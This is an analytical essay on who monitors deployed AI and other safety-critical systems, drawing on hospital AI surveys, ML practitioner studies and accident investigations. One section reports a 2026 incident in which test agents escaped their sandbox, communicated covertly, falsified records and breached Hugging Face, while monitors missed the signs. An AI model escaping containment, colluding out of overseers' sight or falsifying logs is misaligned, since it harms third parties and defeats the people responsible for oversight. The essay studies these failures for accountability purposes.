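In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The report draws on 87 papers and three online workshops that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held in April and May 2025. One workshop had 33 participants from federal agencies, another had 26 invited outside experts, and the third had 157 participants from NIST's AI Consortium. These figures add up to 216, but the report gives the total as more than 250.

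The researchers sorted what they heard and read into six categories of monitoring. The last column of the table applies the categories to the hypothetical hospital.

| Category | Question it answers | Holder in the hospital's responsibility table |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Patient safety nurse and data team |
| Operational | Does the service stay consistent across its infrastructure? | IT manager, for the previous version only |
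| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | Ward manager, in part, through the number of alerts |
| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Nobody |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant laws and rules? | Nobody |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Nobody |

The hospital's analysts started from harm to patients on the wards, so, unsurprisingly, they assigned no one to half the categories. The categories are useful for checking a finished table, but they don't help anyone decide who should take on the unassigned ones.

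Rao and colleagues list who should monitor as one of the field's open questions. Participants asked who was responsible for fixing incidents and how to avoid putting the burden on end users. One asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" European law divides monitoring between provider and deployer but lets each choose the people who do it.

Even a person with a clear duty to monitor a system may lack the records to do it. The parts of an AI system often run on separate servers, and the report lists fragmented logging as a barrier to monitoring. For example, to explain why the hospital's model missed a patient, the patient safety nurse might need the laboratory's record of a blood test, the model's record of the score and the ward's record of the alert. If three departments keep these in different formats, she may be able to count missed patients but not find out why the model missed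 them.

Other information is split between companies. A developer knows how it trained its model but doesn't learn how customers use it unless the customers monitor that use and report back. Customers cannot see inside the model or follow what outside applications do with their data. Sharing logs would help, but the logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and developers have often promised business customers privacy. Employers also miss some use when staff consult AI services through personal accounts.

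Participants complained that they had no agreed standard for what to measure or what to do after finding an anomaly. Some did not know whether to report a model's odd behaviour through the same channel as a security flaw. Others mentioned the cost of monitoring and the difficulty of hiring people who could do it. One said companies had no reason to build monitoring until customers wanted it.

The report is good evidence that these problems exist, but it cannot show how common they are, because the researchers counted remarks and papers rather than organisations. At the largest workshop, about 84 of the 157 people described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as deployers or distributors, though some chose more than one role. Many participants may therefore have known monitoring more from research than from daily work.

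### Who is accountable in American hospitals

Hospitals are one of the few settings with national figures. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyses a survey that the American Hospital Association sends to every hospital's chief executive, with a request that the person who knows most about the hospital's information technology complete it. Between April and September 2024, the association received replies from 2,253 general hospitals, a 51% response rate. Of those that gave a clear answer, 71% used predictive models within their electronic patient records, up from 66% the year before.

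The survey asked what share of these models the hospital had evaluated on its own patients' data, with one line for "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring". Among hospitals that used models, 58% reported doing this for all or most of them and 20% for some or a few. Another 18% did not know, which leaves about 3% that said "none".

Chang and colleagues report that 79% of hospitals evaluate or monitor models after putting them into use, but this includes hospitals that do so for only a few models. The share that do so for all or most of their models, 58%, is more relevant to a patient, who cannot tell which models the hospital has left out. Even 58% may overstate ongoing monitoring, because a hospital could truthfully count a model it checked once, a month after launch. By comparison, 71% of hospitals had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy, which suggests that some hospitals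 test a model and then stop monitoring it.

Two other analyses give similar results but are not independent confirmation, because they use the same survey. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* puts the share that monitored after launch at 58.1%. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, report a lower share, 53.3%, probably partly because they included hospitals whose models run outside the patient record.

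The 2023 survey did not ask about monitoring after launch. An early study of its results, reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, found that 61% of hospitals with models had checked them locally for accuracy and 44% had checked them for bias. According to Chang and colleagues, the share that had locally checked all or most of their models for bias rose from 44% to 57% in a year.

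The 2024 survey also asked who in the hospital or its parent organisation was "accountable for evaluating models", and let respondents tick every answer that applied.

| Accountable party | Share of hospitals |
|---|---|
| A committee or task force for predictive models | 66% |
| Heads of divisions or departments | 60% |
| A clinical decision support committee or other general committee | 56% |
| A senior executive, such as the chief information officer | 55% |
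| IT staff | 41% |
| None of these | 3% |

About three-quarters of hospitals named more than one accountable party, and 38% named four or five. Chang and colleagues compare this to finance, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors act as three lines of defence. The comparison is generous, because those three groups have different duties and the survey had no question about whether a hospital's accountable parties do different things. A hospital that named five parties may have several layers of checking, or five groups that each rely on the others. In the simulated chemical plant, people checked less when they believed a partner was monitoring the same system.

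The respondent was typically the chief information officer, and more than half the hospitals named an executive of that kind as accountable, so many respondents were probably rating their own work. People tend to rate their own work too favorably, although 18% of respondents admitted that they did not know, which suggests that some answered carefully.

### Models that come from a vendor

In 2024, 80% of hospitals with predictive models used some from the developer of their patient record system, 52% used models from other companies, and 50% used models they had built themselves. The survey cannot show how often hospitals leave monitoring to the company that supplied the model, because its list of accountable parties had no entry for vendors. A hospital that relied entirely on its supplier would have to tick "none of the above" or name whoever manages the contract, so the 3% who chose "none"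 are not a measure of reliance on vendors.

Later results are unlikely to fill this gap. The American Hospital Association's *2026 AHA Information Technology IT Survey* (2026) adds a question about evaluating generative AI and specifies that monitoring is "of accuracy, bias or impact", but it still asks only who inside the hospital or health system is accountable.

A strong hospital committee may also exclude some vendors' products from its oversight. In 2022, *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* described the committee at UW Health, an American health system. The committee's principles called for testing models, including those from outside vendors, on the health system's own data. However, the committee did not necessarily oversee AI inside an approved medical device if the health system could not modify it and its performance was already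 well known. This saves effort, but someone still needs to know when the hospital should stop using a device it cannot modify.

Interviews suggest that the uncertainty extends well beyond vendors. *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025) drew on interviews with 21 clinicians, computer scientists, and specialists in clinical data, law and policy. The researchers found them through personal contacts, academic websites and recommendations from earlier interviewees. All were involved in academic research to some degree, so they may have thought more about unassigned duties than most hospital managers have. A convenience sample like this can show how duties go unassigned, but not how many hospitals have the problem.

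### Small hospitals and large ones

Chang and colleagues also break down the 2024 results by hospital type. The last column below appears to count hospitals that monitored all or most of their models, since its values are consistent with the overall figure of 58%.

| Type of hospital | Uses predictive models | Of those, monitors after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 beds | 59% | 53% |
| 100 to 399 beds | 80% | 61% |
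| 400 beds or more | 96% | 65% |
| Independent | 37% | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 62% |
| Government-owned | 44% | 48% |
| Non-profit | 80% | 56% |
| For-profit | 69% | 81% |
| Uses the leading vendor's record system | 90% | 63% |
| Uses another vendor's record system | 50% | 49% |

Small hospitals monitor less than large ones by 12 percentage points, and independent hospitals monitor less than members of a system by 24. A likely reason for the larger gap is that a small hospital in a system can use the system's data scientists, while an independent one has to hire its own or go without. The survey breakdown cannot confirm this, because small hospitals are also more likely to be rural or independent, and it does not separate these effects. Healthcare Dive, reporting on the 2023 survey, likewise linked local evaluation to money and to the technical skill to build models.

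Lack of monitoring is also common in large hospitals. Of every 100 hospitals with at least 400 beds, about 96 use predictive models, and roughly 34 of those do not report monitoring most of their models. Of every 100 small hospitals, 59 use models, and about 28 of those do not report monitoring most of them. Because large hospitals also treat many more patients, most people exposed to a poorly monitored model are probably in larger hospitals.

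The high figure among for-profit hospitals calls for caution. These hospitals reported almost the same rates for accuracy (83%), bias (83%) and monitoring (81%). This could mean that a few chains gave one answer for all their hospitals. A head office can accurately describe its policy without knowing whether staff at each site follow it.

Non-response adds further uncertainty. The researchers weighted the results to match hospitals nationally by size, ownership, region and similar characteristics, but weighting cannot correct for careful hospitals being more likely to respond. If 58% of the hospitals that replied monitor most of their models but only 40% of the others do, the national figure would be about 49%.

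Hospitals have adopted generative AI without first becoming good at monitoring. Everson and colleagues found that 31.5% used a large language model within their patient records in 2024. Among hospitals with predictive models, 40.4% of those that monitored most of their models used generative AI, compared with 39.4% of the rest. Of the hospitals that did not consistently check accuracy, check bias or monitor after launch, 28% had adopted it. The hospitals that did monitor were more likely to plan to adopt it within a year (39.4% against 17.5%), perhaps because some were preparing their checks first.

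### The handover in machine-learning teams

In companies that build their own models, data scientists commonly develop a model and engineers keep it running. During the 2021–2022 academic year, researchers interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers from companies in several sectors. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2024), a revised version of the study first published as *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), describes engineers who prepare data, run experiments, test models during a staged release, and then monitor them and respond to problems. Throughout, the engineers talk to data scientists and product staff in person, by chat message and through ticketing systems.

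Responsibility in these teams seems fairly clear, and the handover looks more like an ongoing conversation than a single transfer, so the engineer can ask why the model behaves as it does. But, as at the Cork waterworks, knowledge that isn't written down can be lost when people leave.

The way the researchers recruited interviewees also made it likely that the models they heard about had clear owners. They used their professional networks and open calls in online groups to find engineers responsible for developing, retraining, monitoring and deploying a model in use. Every interviewee therefore looked after at least one model, and models that nobody looked after would have been missed.

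Other early studies found less monitoring. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) summarises a survey of 188 practitioners by Zimelewicz and colleagues, which found that most models in use were not monitored. It also describes interviews with 20 practitioners by Lewis and colleagues, who looked for mismatches between different teams' assumptions about a system. The most prominent mismatch after launch was a lack of logs, performance measures and user feedback. This left the people running the model responsible for monitoring it without the feedback that the control loop requires.

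Naveed and colleagues' own survey covered 91 practitioners in 11 countries, 70% of whom had encountered problems in systems already in use, such as declining accuracy, slow responses and security violations. Respondents found monitoring tools hard to set up, and said monitoring added to their workload and produced so many alerts that people grew tired of them. Two-thirds worked in teams of ten or fewer, where the same people may build and run a model. A small team avoids a handover between builders and operators, but is also less likely to have an independent monitor.

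This was another convenience sample. The researchers recruited 63 participants through social media, mostly by direct message on LinkedIn, and kept 28 from a website that pays people to take part in research. More than a third of the participants lived in Pakistan, and about half had three years' experience or less. The questionnaire mainly covered problems, methods and priorities, so it reveals more about what monitoring is like than about who is accountable for it.

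### Ownership when the cause is unknown

A much wider review suggests that the problem of ownership persists. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) examined 37 academic publications and 57 other sources, including many websites for monitoring tools. Of these 94 sources, 30 reported unclear responsibilities, divided ownership or missing skills. The only more common problem, reported in 31, was finding the cause of a fault in a system with many connected parts.

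The two problems probably reinforce each other. If the hospital's model suddenly misses more patients, the cause could be the laboratory's data, the latest refit or a faulty server, and each has a different owner. Until someone finds the cause, each owner can reasonably suspect another's part. The organisation therefore needs to make one named person responsible for investigating, whichever part turns out to be at fault. The patient safety nurse can raise the alarm, but nobody in the hospital's table is responsible for tracing the cause.

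Automation has done little to remove the need for such a person. The review found that software now does most of the detecting and alerting, while people still decide what to measure and investigate what the software finds. Ten sources offered some help with the organisational problems, mainly through simpler dashboards, documentation and general frameworks, which reduce the skill that monitoring requires. The review still lists as unsolved how to divide duties across teams, how to manage handovers between them and who owns the decision to escalate.

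Although 30 of 94 sources report a problem, the share of companies that have it may differ. Vendors also have a commercial reason to describe the problems their products address. The stronger evidence comes from studies of practitioners, which include eight interview studies with a total of 126 participants and seven surveys with a total of 720. There is much less evidence that the proposed remedies work. Of 78 sources that presented a method or tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation and only nine tested it in a live system.

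### A named owner is not a working monitor

Responsibility is clearest where one team builds, runs and monitors its own model, as the engineers studied by Shankar and colleagues did, although such a team is checking its own work. Hospitals nearly always name someone to evaluate models, but it is harder to establish how they divide the work, especially for a vendor's model. Responsibility is least settled between organisations, where neither side has all the information.

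Resources explain only some of these differences. Belonging to a larger hospital system appears to help a small hospital monitor its models. But contracts and law, not money, determine whether a hospital has the right to inspect a vendor's training data and whether the vendor must report faults found at other hospitals.

Surveys that count named owners are likely to overstate how much monitoring takes place. In 2024, 97% of American hospitals with predictive models named at least one accountable party, but only 58% said they had evaluated or monitored most of their models after launch. At least 39% of these hospitals therefore had an accountable party without reporting that level of monitoring. At 18% of hospitals, the respondent did not know whether any monitoring had taken place.

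The national survey covered only the holder column of the hypothetical hospital's table and, loosely, the feedback column. It had no question about whether an accountable committee could withdraw a model, as one hospital did when it switched off its sepsis alert.

A better survey would choose one model in each hospital and ask when someone last checked it, what result would have led them to act, and who could have switched it off that night. Researchers could then visit a random sample of the hospitals and compare the answers with the records. The visits would cost more than a questionnaire alone, but even fifty would give a rough idea of how far to trust the answers from the other hospitals.

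## What accident and incident investigations found

Accident investigators can check what people say about their own monitoring against software logs, recordings and telephone records, while researchers who survey organisations usually have to accept it. After a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the driver said that just before the crash she had been using the tablet that connected her to the car's software. The tablet's data showed that she had not, and other records showed that her phone was streaming a television programme.

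Accident and incident investigations can establish who was supposed to monitor the system, what information reached them, whether anyone checked on them, and how long a response took. The reliability of the findings depends on who investigated, because a public agency can demand evidence that a company might prefer to leave out of its own report.

### Überlingen: one controller at night

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo jet collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on the two planes. Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company, was directing both aircraft from Zurich. Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accident Investigation published its report in 2004. The bureau had the radar data and the radio and cockpit recordings, so its main findings do not depend on Skyguide's account.

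One of the two controllers on the night shift had gone to rest, as controllers often did when traffic was light, leaving the other to watch two workstations. He was also guiding a delayed flight towards a nearby airport. Skyguide's managers should have made sure that every open workstation had a controller, but they had tolerated the one-person arrangement for years.

Technicians were working on the Zurich control centre's equipment that night. Their work disabled the main telephone line and, without the controller's knowledge, the visual warning for aircraft on course to collide. Controllers in Karlsruhe, Germany, saw a warning on their own equipment about two minutes before the collision. They had no control over aircraft that Zurich was directing, and they could not reach Zurich by phone.

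Forty-three seconds before the collision, the Zurich controller told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later TCAS, the onboard collision avoidance system, issued instructions for the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. The controller did not know about the TCAS instructions.

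The designers of TCAS, the airborne collision-avoidance system, assumed that pilots would follow it even when a controller told them otherwise. After the 2002 mid-air collision at Überlingen, German investigators found that the international rules, the manufacturer's guidance and the airlines' manuals were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Russian airline's manual treated the controller's instructions as the most important protection against a collision, and the crew had not practised with TCAS in a simulator. Seventeen months before the accident, two Japan Airlines aircraft had narrowly missed each other after one crew followed a controller instead of TCAS. Each airline was responsible for training its own pilots, but apparently nobody was checking whether crews from different countries would respond to conflicting instructions in the same way.

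### Tempe: a driver whom nobody watched

The car in Tempe belonged to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, which was testing self-driving software on public roads. It was travelling at about 45 miles per hour when a woman began to push a bicycle across the road ahead of it. One employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and the software and take over in an emergency.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal blame. According to its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the driver spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact, looked up about one second before it, and began to steer away 0.02 seconds before it.

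The driver had a clear view of the road, and streetlights lit the pedestrian's path. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact and, at its speed, could have stopped in 2.1 seconds of full braking. The NTSB subtracted the second figure from the first and concluded that an attentive driver had about two seconds after the curve to start braking. This estimate seems cautious, because braking would also have delayed the car's arrival at the point of impact. The car had 243 feet available and needed about 70 feet to stop, which would have given the driver roughly 2.7 seconds.

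The car's software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded her previous positions, so it never predicted her path. It identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second, in case the alarm was false and to give the driver time to take over. After that second, it was programmed not to brake at full force unless this could prevent the collision.

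Uber had removed two other safeguards. One was an automatic emergency brake from Volvo, which built the car. It switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements and found that its brake would have avoided a collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the others. Volvo was testing its own product, but a British research centre that re-enacted the crash with a dummy got similar results.

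About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped sending a second employee in each car to note unusual events on a laptop. Uber reasoned that the driver could do this alone with a new tablet, and the change let Uber put more cars on the road. The NTSB agreed that the tablet simplified the task, but found that the driver now had more to do and had lost a colleague who might have noticed the danger or reminded her of her duty.

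Supervisors were supposed to check on the drivers, and a driver-facing camera in every car let them do so, but they rarely watched the videos. Uber could not say how often they did, and told investigators that checks usually followed a report of misconduct. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks caught 18 drivers breaking the rule against using phones. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. In a centre with 254 drivers and 16 supervisors, 18 was a lot to find when most checks followed a report, and it should have prompted a wider search.

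Investigators of the Uber crash found no sign that anyone had reviewed videos of the driver involved. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving and had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017, but her managers could not tell from either fact whether she watched the road. Uber also had no safety division, and its head of operations served as safety manager despite having no experience in safety management.

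Neither Arizona nor the federal government made up for the gaps in Uber's own safety oversight. Arizona did not require developers to apply for permission to test. From March 2018, it required a written statement from developers testing cars with nobody inside, but this did not cover Uber's occupied cars, and the state had no process for verifying the statements it received. The federal road safety agency invited developers to submit safety self-assessments, but submission was voluntary and the agency did not publish any evaluation of those it received.

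The NTSB gave the driver's failure to monitor as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and failure to address complacency, Arizona's insufficient oversight, and the pedestrian's decision to cross there. This ordering is open to question, because experiments on complacency suggest that a person watching reliable software alone will often stop paying attention, and Uber had designed the job that way. Still, the driver deliberately broke a rule she knew by streaming a programme, and the investigators were right to include that.

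### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of what is known about OpenAI's monitoring comes from its own technical report, published in August.

OpenAI had automated monitors that read its agents' written reasoning, but it had concentrated them on coding work by its staff. The 99.9% figure it published in March covered internal coding traffic, and this test was a research workload. Readers could easily have taken the figure to describe all the company's agents. During the breach, detection depended on ordinary security tools and the people who answered their alerts.

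| Date in 2026 | What reached OpenAI's staff | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using an unapproved channel to communicate with others, and saw forbidden internet access | OpenAI's report records no response |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about activity inside the research environment | Traced it to a hacking test; on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
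| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of a shared internal service | Took the service offline, closed the routes they had found, and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced an attack by an unknown party the day before | Asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A security tool raised an alert about unusual account activity | Began to stop the tests about five and a half hours later |
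| 20 July | Stolen credentials in OpenAI's files matched ones that Hugging Face had replaced | Told Hugging Face and began containment |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI connected the breach with its own test on 20 July, nine days after the breach began. It had received an alert about earlier activity in the same kind of test on 27 June, 23 days before. A faster alert would not have helped on 27 June, because the alert reached the right people and they let the test continue.

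In June, on-call staff found that agents were communicating through an improvised channel. OpenAI reports that in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the channel or its importance. The company repaired the software faults and restarted its tests, and agents reached the internet again within about a day. An engineer could fix every listed fault without being responsible for finding out why agents kept looking for new ones.

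After the breach, OpenAI reviewed training records and found an earlier warning. During one of the training runs behind the model mainly responsible for the breach, agents had increasingly probed parts of their environment outside their tasks. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed at a fairly constant rate, but the more serious cases rose sharply. Anyone watching only the total would have missed the change, just as a steady total error rate can hide a rise in missed patients in the hypothetical hospital.

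OpenAI also seems to have assumed that the test's tasks were possible. No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and the test's creators had warned that some might be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI now considers them an important reason why agents looked for a way out. Someone assigned to count the unsolved tasks could have questioned the test before it ran.

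OpenAI says that if its current monitoring had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but OpenAI had already studied the incident closely when it made the claim. It does not say how many harmless tests the same monitor would flag, and staff had already dismissed one genuine alert.

### What the outside researchers could confirm

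OpenAI let two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, work at its offices for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had used the main unapproved channel and about 700 had taken part in the attack.

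This is good evidence about the agents, but it does not corroborate OpenAI's account of its own staff, because the agreed scope left out the company's investigation, its earlier training incidents and its plans for improvement. The researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication. Hugging Face's announcement provides outside confirmation of one date, but OpenAI is the only source for the May, June and July alerts and for what staff decided about them. The company did volunteer facts that embarrass it, which is a reason to give its account some weight.

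Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the records they evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI states that none of the falsification attempts it observed affected the logs that its monitors read. These findings are hard to reconcile. They could both be correct if the monitors use a different set of logs, but an outsider cannot tell whether they do.

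The terms of access also limited the researchers' independence. They took no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work, although the researchers say the report notes any other removal that was important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of their drafting choices, whereas the NTSB does not need an invitation from Uber to investigate it again.

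METR has since called for fuller investigations of such incidents. The Decoder reports that these would determine which safeguards were active, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether the developer's planned remedies address the causes. METR expects this could take weeks or months, compared with the six days that METR and Redwood staff had at OpenAI. A full investigation of the monitoring would also need interviews with the people who received the alerts.

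### Two companies with half the evidence each

Hugging Face detected the attack and stopped it without knowing who was behind it. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before OpenAI came forward. OpenAI had records of its agents' activity but did not know that Hugging Face was among the victims.

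The two companies were in contact on 17 July, three days before either understood the connection. OpenAI was asking as a customer worried about its data. Nobody appears to have been responsible for asking whether OpenAI's own agents might have carried out the attack. By then the company knew that agents in an earlier hacking test had broken into one of its internal services.

OpenAI and Hugging Face finally made the connection by comparing evidence. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files its agents had left on a third company's service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the address of an OpenAI server. If either company had sent the other a list of suspicious accounts and addresses on 17 July, they might have saved three days. The breach was over by then, but agents were still active in OpenAI's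 systems and did further damage there on 19 July.

A company can assign this duty to one named person in advance. When staff discover that an agent has reached the internet without permission, that person should find out which outside systems it accessed and warn their owners, even before the company is sure of the facts. The owners also need an address for sending warnings to the company. The Karlsruhe controllers had such a channel to Zurich, but its telephone line was out of service, so somebody also has to test the channel.

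### Patterns across the cases

None of these organisations had left monitoring unassigned. The failures came from what surrounded the assignment.

| | Überlingen | Tempe | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned monitor | One controller at two workstations | One test driver | Security tools and on-call staff |
| Feedback | No visual warning of conflicts; no knowledge of what TCAS had ordered | A clear view of the road, which she was not watching | Security alerts, but little automated reading of agents' reasoning in research work |
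| Who checked the monitor | Managers, who tolerated one-person nights | Supervisors, who rarely watched the videos | Nobody whom OpenAI's report names |
| Response | 43 seconds before the collision | About one second before the impact | Nine days after the breach began |
| Main source | German investigators | US investigators, with data from police, Uber and Volvo | OpenAI, with outside researchers on the agents' behaviour |

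The Zurich controller was responsible for keeping the two aircraft apart, but he lacked adequate feedback because the equipment that should have warned him was partly disabled. OpenAI's leaders were in a similar position in early July, when they were responsible for responding to an incident without knowing about its most worrying feature.

Others had feedback but no authority to act on it. The Karlsruhe controllers saw the danger but could not direct the aircraft. Uber's software detected the emergency but was programmed to wait for the driver, who could brake but was looking elsewhere and had not seen the pedestrian. This separation of information and authority lasted about a second.

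The checks on the monitors also failed, and the two failures needed different remedies. Skyguide's managers knew that one controller often worked alone and accepted it, so more information would not have changed their behaviour. Someone above them needed the power to insist on a second controller. Uber's supervisors probably did not know how often drivers looked at their phones, because they seldom watched the videos. They would have found out by watching a sample each week.

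The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery is an extreme case of failing to act on warnings. Leveson reports that, as at Bhopal, company audits and assessments had identified serious risks and managers did not intervene. Cultural assessments consistently found that the refinery discouraged staff from reporting safety problems to their superiors. Responsibility and authority were also spread so widely that it was unclear who had to act on a finding.

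At Tempe and Überlingen, as at Zeebrugge, the danger came from a combination of separate decisions. Uber had technical or commercial reasons for disabling Volvo's brake, delaying its own software's braking and removing the second employee. Each decision made safety depend more on the remaining driver, but no one was responsible for assessing their combined effect. In Zurich, the maintenance work would have been less dangerous with two controllers on duty, and one controller might have coped if the warning and the telephone had worked.

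### Hindsight and the missing successes

Hindsight bias is a serious objection to drawing lessons from any of these cases, because people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how foreseeable it was. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff told some people the outcome of a historical event and found that they rated it as more likely than people who had not been told. They were largely unaware that the knowledge had influenced them. Similarly, an investigator reading OpenAI's June alert already knows which of that month's alerts mattered, and so may overestimate how easy it was to recognize its importance at the time.

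The wording of reports can strengthen this impression. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". OpenAI writes that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' wording makes the decision sound careless, while OpenAI's makes it sound excusable. Both accounts need to be checked against what the on-call staff knew on 27 June.

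Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST) is Leveson's method for investigating accidents. As in System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), investigators start from the hazard, the safety constraint and the control structure, but they draw the control structure as it existed at the time of the accident. For each controller, they ask what it was responsible for, what it did, what feedback it had, what it assumed about the system and why its action seemed reasonable. They also look for weaknesses that affected several controllers at once, such as poor communication or gradual change.

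An investigation of the June alert using this approach would begin with the on-call staff's process model, meaning their understanding of what the agents were doing. The agents' task was to hack, so signs of hacking may have looked like a test going to plan. Investigators would find out whether the staff had a written limit for stopping a test, whether they had the authority to stop one, and what would have happened to them if they had stopped one unnecessarily. OpenAI's report does not answer these questions. OpenAI plans to clarify who may pause or end such activity, which suggests that the authority was uncertain.

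CAST also keeps investigators from stopping too early. Leveson separates three levels of cause: the events that led directly to the loss, the conditions that produced those events, and the wider reasons those conditions existed. In Tempe, the first level would be the collision, the second would be the distracted driver and the delayed braking, and the third would be that no one at the company was responsible for assessing how its changes affected safety. But the NTSB found the third level without using CAST, so a thorough conventional investigation can find it too. Leveson's case for the method would be stronger if separate teams had investigated the same accidents with and without it.

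The method reduces the temptation to judge people by the outcome, but investigators still know the outcome and are likely to choose to examine the decisions that led to the harm. In her work on leading indicators, Leveson holds that major accidents always have warning signs, but concedes that people may be able to recognise them only afterwards. If so, finding a sign after an accident is weak evidence that anyone could have recognised it before.

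The objection about hindsight weakens some findings more than others. The NTSB's estimate that an attentive driver could have stopped rests on speed, distance and braking force, which would have been the same if the pedestrian had jumped clear. The finding that Uber seldom reviewed its videos was already true before the crash. Claims that a particular person should have understood a particular signal are much weaker.

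CAST does not address the other half of the objection, that investigators mostly see failures. Uber's test cars had covered the route in Tempe about 50,000 times before the crash. Skyguide had left one controller on duty on many nights when nothing happened. An arrangement present in an accident may also be present on thousands of ordinary days, though these records do not show that the arrangements were safe, since rare accidents can follow long runs of luck.

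Judging the decision of 27 June requires the same missing comparison. If OpenAI's staff had traced 200 alerts to hacking tests that year, let every test continue, and seen harm only once, the decision would look like normal practice. The fault would then lie in a rule that took too little account of how bad the one case could be. If there had been only three such alerts, the decision would look much more like an individual mistake. OpenAI has not published how many there were.

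Investigators could make some of these comparisons with little effort. A random sample of Uber's stored videos would have shown whether the driver's behaviour was unusual. For the three months before the breach, OpenAI could list every alert that staff linked to a test, what they decided and what happened next.

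## Control structures before and after they were revised

An investigation can explain why a monitor failed, but someone still has to decide who will do what afterward. NASA reassigned its safety duties after losing the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, and soon reassigned them again. The University of Michigan's hospital switched off a sepsis alert early in the COVID-19 pandemic. OpenAI and Anthropic restricted some of their work in the summer of 2026 and promised to let outsiders watch more of it.

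### NASA's Independent Technical Authority

Before the Columbia accident, the shuttle programme's managers were responsible for safety as well as cost and schedule, and the programme paid for the safety staff whose job was to challenge them. The accident investigation board recommended that an authority independent of the programme control technical requirements and any waivers to them. NASA called its version the Independent Technical Authority and put its Chief Engineer in charge. All shuttles stayed grounded until July 2005.

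According to Leveson, the Chief Engineer's main control actions were maintaining technical standards and approving each project's technical requirements, any changes to them, and every waiver or other exception. Because one person could not do all this, the Chief Engineer delegated parts of the work to "warrant holders", experts with personal authority over one system, such as the shuttle's orbiter, or one engineering discipline.

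Warrant holders did not report to project managers, and their funding came from a general pool at headquarters. A project manager still controlled the budget and schedule but could not overrule a warrant holder on human safety. If they disagreed, headquarters decided. The Chief Engineer remained responsible for checking that the warrant holders did their work. NASA reassigned the duties, authority and funding together, through a new policy and a set of procedures.

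When NASA designed the arrangement, analysts used an early version of Leveson's method to look for ways it could still decay. Outside pressure could gradually weaken the standards. A warrant holder might approve designs without checking them against the safety requirements, until waivers became routine. Reviews might take so long that engineers began to work around them. According to Leveson, unsafe waivers, routine waivers and slow reviews had all contributed to the loss of Columbia, and the financial and political pressures behind them remained when flights resumed.

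She proposes review time as a leading indicator. Somebody would record how long the authority took to approve requests, and if the time rose significantly, NASA would find out why and change the structure to reduce it. This could reveal a problem before engineers started to evade the reviews. Review time alone would not reveal routine waivers, because a warrant holder who approves every request without reading it takes very little time. NASA would also have needed to track how many requests the warrant holders refused and recheck a sample of those they approved.

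Leveson answers the complaint that the resulting list of 250 risks is too long to use by saying that the shuttle programme was already collecting 600 metrics a month. The comparison is rough, because a risk may need several measurements or none.

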